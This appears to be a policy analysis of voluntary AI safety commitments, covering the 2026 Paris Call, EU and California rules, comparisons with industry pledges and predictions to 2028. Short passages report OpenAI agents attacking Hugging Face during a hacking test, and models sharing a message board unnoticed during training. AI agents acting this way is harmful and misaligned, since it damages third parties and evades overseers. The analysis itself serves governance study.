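On 9 November a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries but not the missing company. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Neither includes Google, Meta, xAI or the governments of the United States and China.

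The developers' two main promises in Paris were to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The second promise is useful because some of the worst possible accidents could happen before a model reaches the public. But a company could keep that promise without ever shutting down a model. The Seoul promise included a condition for stopping, but the Paris text has none.

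The promise on outside testing is weaker still. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways that fit their existing arrangements. A company that allows no outside testing today could argue that this is its existing arrangement. The declaration also has no deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth is hard to dispute.

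The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, outsiders could compare models from different companies far more easily. They also agreed to strengthen the reporting of serious incidents, including cases in which a company loses control of an AI system. They agreed only to explore whether this reporting needs a new coordinating body.

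### Which promises have become law

Having a safety framework is now a legal duty for the largest developers in two important jurisdictions:

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with a code of practice | Senate Bill 53 |
| Framework | Companies that sign the code must give theirs to the EU's AI Office | Large developers must publish theirs and follow it |
| Danger thresholds | Measurable, with at least one level that the model hasn't reached | The framework must describe them |
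| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover | $1 million per violation |

The EU's code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties to manage severe risks. Under the Act's timetable, these duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission could fine companies for breaking them from August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

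For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's $1 million maximum. A million dollars is far less than the value of launching a leading model a month early, though a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

California's law requires companies to keep whatever promises they make in their frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vaguely. A company that wrote "we will pause" and then carried on could be fined, but it would probably be safe if it had written "we may consider pausing." Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

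Companies can also leave their strongest promises out of the documents these laws require. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so regulators may have no power to enforce the policy.

The EU's code comes closer to the Seoul promise, because its signatories may go ahead with a model only if they have found its severe risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's supervision. Neither the EU nor California has set a common level of risk at which every developer must stop.

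The US federal government still relies on AI companies to regulate themselves. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies voluntarily share with the government models that have advanced hacking abilities, Newsday reports. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 said they would follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and no federal law has yet replaced those commitments.

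## What does this record predict for voluntary AI safety commitments?

Going by the older pledges, AI companies will probably keep publishing safety frameworks and testing their own models. They probably won't stop at a danger threshold while a rival carries on, unless a government makes them. They will probably only partly keep their promises on outside testing, security and incidents.

### Six predictions

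These predictions run to the end of 2028. "Developers" in the table means Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which signed the White House accord in September 2026. It excludes the sixth signatory, Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. The percentages are judgements of how likely each prediction is to come true.

| Promise | Closest earlier promise | Prediction | Confidence | Seen so far | Outcome known first? |
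|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Drug companies' common framework for factory waste | At least ten of the 12 companies with a framework still have one | 95% | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories published one | Yes |
| Test before release | Drug companies' checks of their own factories | All five developers publish safety tests for nearly all major models, by their own standards | 80% | Testing is common, but some tests no longer tell companies much | Mostly |
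| Allow outside testing | Certification of antibiotic factories | It spreads, but no developer lets outsiders block a release unless a law requires it | 80% | Slow start in 2024; outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic | Partly |
| Secure model weights | Discharge limits at drug companies' own plants | Security improves, but no independent audit shows that a developer can keep out the best state hackers | 70% | Little public evidence either way | No |
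| Share incident information | Drug companies' promise to keep sharing resistance data | At least one developer turns out to have kept a serious incident from the public for over three months | 65% | New promises in Paris, with no deadlines | No |
| Halt at a danger threshold | Drug companies' promise to invest in research | No developer halts for six months at its own threshold while a rival continues, unless a government orders it | 90% | Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise, then delayed one model by six weeks | Partly |

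The last column matters because it is easy to "predict" something that has already happened. The first row mostly describes the past, and Anthropic's change of policy shaped the last row. The rows on weights and incidents are the fairest tests of the older record, but they are the least certain.

An AI safety framework is a document with a deadline, like the drug companies' framework for factory waste. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford) reports that at least five companies published one around the Paris summit in early 2025. The EU and California now require frameworks, so continued publication will be little evidence of the pledge's strength. The wording of the frameworks is less likely to last. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to these documents, found that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed a commitment about deleting model weights.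 The company had announced that it was dropping firm unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention this one.

In outside testing, as in factory certification, the company usually decides what outsiders examine. Under the White House accord, each company has an external auditor assess whether its internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Controls can work as designed and still let a dangerous model through. Audits of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness.

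A developer has reason to protect its weights because a thief could sell its most valuable product. But if a hostile state steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, most of the damage falls on other people, so companies will tend to spend too little on stopping the most capable thieves. RAND studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. It notes that competition raises doubts about self-regulation, but warns that overly strict rules could shut out small firms.

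An AI developer that halts is in a position closer to that of drug companies in antibiotic research than to that of traders under the soy moratorium. A trader could replace the soy it refused with soy from old pasture, but a developer that halts has no second frontier model to sell and can't know how long the halt will last. The drug companies also faced an open-ended cost, and most of them retreated from antibiotic research.

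### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A handful of companies build the most capable models, much as a handful of traders bought most of the Amazon's soy. They also share some of the harm when one of them has a safety failure. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. But restraint also puts a company at a disadvantage. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many people in the industry thought by July 2026 that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk one alone.

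However, nothing measures AI risk the way satellites measure cleared forest. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. A company can evidently miss a serious problem in its own training, so an outsider is unlikely to spot every broken promise. The companies also define safety, test for it and interpret the results themselves, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

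The amount of computing used to train a model is the closest AI equivalent to satellite images of deforestation. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But a model can also gain ability after training, by working longer on each question or making many attempts, as Ansari explains in *Beyond Training* (2026). In one of Ansari's illustrations, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations needs only 10²⁴, so a 10²⁵ threshold would miss that model.

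AI safety commitments also require measuring things that keep changing. The soy traders could use one cut-off date for most of the pact's life, but AI companies have to keep revising their frameworks and could loosen them each time.

Rivalry between states makes restraint even harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The concern is reasonable, but a company in any country can make the same argument about a foreign government. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could eventually weaken the argument.

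Companies also had time to fail and try again under the older pledges. The chemical industry did not require outside certification until 16 years after it adopted Responsible Care. But a disaster involving advanced AI might be too large for anyone to learn from afterwards.

How much a partial pledge helps depends on the kind of danger. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and nine of them cut it to 0.2%. The chance of at least one accident in a year falls from about 18% to under 4%. With deliberate misuse, the tenth developer could undo most of the benefit, because every criminal who wants a poorly guarded model can use that one. A small soy trader undermines a deforestation pledge less because it can buy only so much from blocked farms.

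### Could anyone refuse to deal with a careless developer?

The soy pact worked because farms reached the market through a few traders. AI has no equivalent yet. Ordinary customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, as Askell and colleagues point out, any more than airline passengers can judge a plane's software. Several other groups have some of the power the soy traders had.

AI developers need huge numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can supply them, so those suppliers could enforce safety commitments by refusing to sell to violators. But a supplier that refuses a customer loses a large sale, and it usually can't see what customers do with chips it has already delivered. It would need either a government order or a trustworthy list of violators like the one the soy traders shared.

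Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many models run, so they could check customers, keep records and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules while a model is in use, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial operation. But none was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself, and providers have no control over a model that someone downloads and runs elsewhere. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, which gives them a conflict of interest that the soy traders didn't have with the farms they blocked.

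**Insurers.** An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for carelessness or refuse to cover it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that this could make frontier AI safer, but not by default, because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophes. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so one worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it. Trout recommends a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

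**Large customers.** Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen have restricted their use of Anthropic's products over fears about data, according to a headline in The Information that appears above Weinberg's *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*. This shows that big customers will limit their use of a leading developer's products, but these three were protecting their own data. Campaigners might persuade big customers to act over public dangers too, as European soy buyers acted over deforestation in 2006.

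Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and they can see more of a company's conduct than customers can. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices, and that rivals became more interested in a practice after a few candidates turned them down over it. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible. Pressure from recruits and employees works better for inexpensive practices than for a long halt, which would also hurt employees who own shares.

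The US government has come closest to doing what the traders did. In 2026, export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). So developers can stop selling a model when a government insists.

### The case from aviation and nuclear power

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) offers a more hopeful comparison. Using accident statistics, case histories and experts' assessments, it finds that industry bodies have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and it draws four lessons for AI from each. Both industries look more like frontier AI than soy farming does, because they run complex technology in which one failure can kill many people and frighten the public away from every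 company.

American nuclear operators also had a financial stake in one another's safety, which the forest and antibiotic pledges did not create. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator had to buy as much private insurance as it could get, from a syndicate that pooled the risk. If an accident cost more than that insurance covered, every operator had to help pay, as the blogger Reddy explains. For example, if an accident at one of 100 plants left $1 billion uncovered and the plants split the bill equally, each would pay $10 million, however careful it had been. An operator therefore has a reason to find out whether the others are cutting corners. By contrast, a soy trader that kept its promise paid nothing when a rival bought soy from a cleared field.

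The nuclear operators' industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also worked alongside a regulator that could shut down a plant. Unlike AI developers, who compete for the same customers, American utilities mostly served separate regions, so an operator could admit a mistake without losing customers to a competitor.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings companies and regulators together to prevent accidents. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes a similar group for AI, where companies still mostly work on safety separately and react to failures. Airlines have an advantage because everyone can agree that a plane has crashed, and investigators can study the wreckage. A pilot writing for CircleID warns that a proposed reporting system for AI incidents could let companies withhold findings that are embarrassing or bad for business.

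The comparison has the same weakness as a count of famous pledges, because it picks aviation and nuclear power, two industries where safety improved. Better technology and stricter regulators also contributed to that improvement. The chemical industry had a large industry body too, but its Responsible Care program had no visible effect on emissions. This suggests that industry bodies can do a lot for safety when members share liability and a regulator backs them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, AI's industry body, don't share liability for each other's accidents. If a law created that liability, the predictions on outside testing and incident reports would be too pessimistic.

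### A model in which pledges work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of two developers racing for a large prize. Each can take safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skip them and work *s* times as fast. If a developer that skipped precautions wins, a disaster wipes out its winnings with probability *d*.

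Suppose *s* is 1.5, *d* is 50% and the prize is worth 100 for each round of work that a careful developer needs to reach it. If we ignore the small sums earned along the way, a developer's average reward per round is:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is careless | 75 | 37.5 |

Carelessness pays better whatever the rival does, yet both would earn more if both were careful. This conflict arises when

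1 − 1/*s* < *d* < 1 − 1/(3*s*)

or between about 33% and 78% in this example. Below that range, the two developers do better by taking the risk. Above it, the danger is large enough to make them careful without a pledge.

The researchers then let the developers make a pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that has pledged can be punished for carelessness. Punishment slows both the careless developer and the rival that imposes it. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

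When punishment slowed the punisher a little and the cheat a lot, pledges greatly reduced carelessness in the range where the conflict arises. When it slowed both equally, some developers pledged and then cheated. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. Han and colleagues also found that punishing every careless developer, including those that never pledged, could suppress risks worth taking.

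Those results depend on some generous assumptions:

- There are only two developers, although the researchers expect the same broad result with more.
- A developer always finds out when its rival has cheated.
- In the main examples, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer. No AI company can do that to a rival, though a government that controlled its supply of chips might.
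- A disaster costs only the careless developer. The model therefore treats a 30% chance of disaster as worth taking, which would be absurd if the disaster killed bystanders.

If the model included harm to bystanders, caution would be best for society at much lower levels of risk, but developers' own incentives would stay the same. Those incentives would then conflict with society's interests over a wider range of risk levels, and caution would depend more on punishment.

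The model offers some support for conditional promises such as Anthropic's, because the pledgers that succeed in it are careful only when their rival has also pledged. But they also punish a rival that breaks its pledge, and Anthropic has no comparable way to do that.

### Companies that ask for rules

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

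Amodei went further in September, proposing three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei said parts of the second step would need government support because they raise legal difficulties. The soy and palm oil companies had similar difficulties, since both groups faced competition cases over their joint pledges.

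On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a law, including independent audits and a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may outpace humans, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

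Like the drug companies of 2016, these leaders make costly action depend on governments. But the drug companies asked for money, while the AI companies are asking for rules that would restrict their own work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is also much clearer than an "adequate" return, so people could tell whether governments had met the condition.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Fixed costs do favour large firms. Compliance costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, and all of it at a company with $20 million. Legislators could exempt small developers, but some small models are dangerous too, especially if users can download and alter them.

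Karpf (2026) raises a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown, so a slowdown might protect its lead. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. The waiting period would also restrict the leader, which could not immediately use its best model to build a better one.

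The companies' condition has not been met. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The September accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's newest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

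The drug companies' record suggests judging AI companies by what they do while they wait. GSK kept its antibiotic projects when others left the same poor market. Anthropic has delayed its releases and put off the main training of its next model for six weeks. That is a real sacrifice in a close race, but it is far shorter than the halt a serious danger might require.

### What would count against the predictions

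Any of these events by the end of 2028 would be evidence that the older pledges are a poor guide to AI:

- **Frameworks:** three or more of the 12 companies withdraw theirs. If most of the companies that never published one did so without a legal duty, that would also suggest the pledge was stronger than it looks.
- **Testing:** one of the five developers repeatedly releases major models without publishing any safety tests.
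- **Outside testing:** a developer gives outsiders the power to block a release, although no law requires it.
- **Weights:** an independent audit shows that a developer can withstand the most capable state hackers.
- **Incidents:** all five developers promptly publish their serious incidents, including embarrassing ones, and later investigations find nothing important missing.
- **Halting:** a developer stops work on a model for at least six months because it crossed a published threshold, while a rival continues and no government has ordered the halt.

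A delay of a few weeks, a halt caused by technical trouble, or a pause that a government imposed on everyone would not count against the last prediction. The older record suggests that companies would mostly comply with such a government pause, as American drug makers did once the regulator had got all 26 of them to agree.

Some misses are likely even if the percentages are right. If the six outcomes were independent, we would expect about 1.2 misses on average, with about a 9% chance of three or more. But a major accident or new law could change several outcomes at once, so they aren't independent. Three misses without such an event would be a strong sign that AI companies behave differently from the drug makers, traders and meatpackers.
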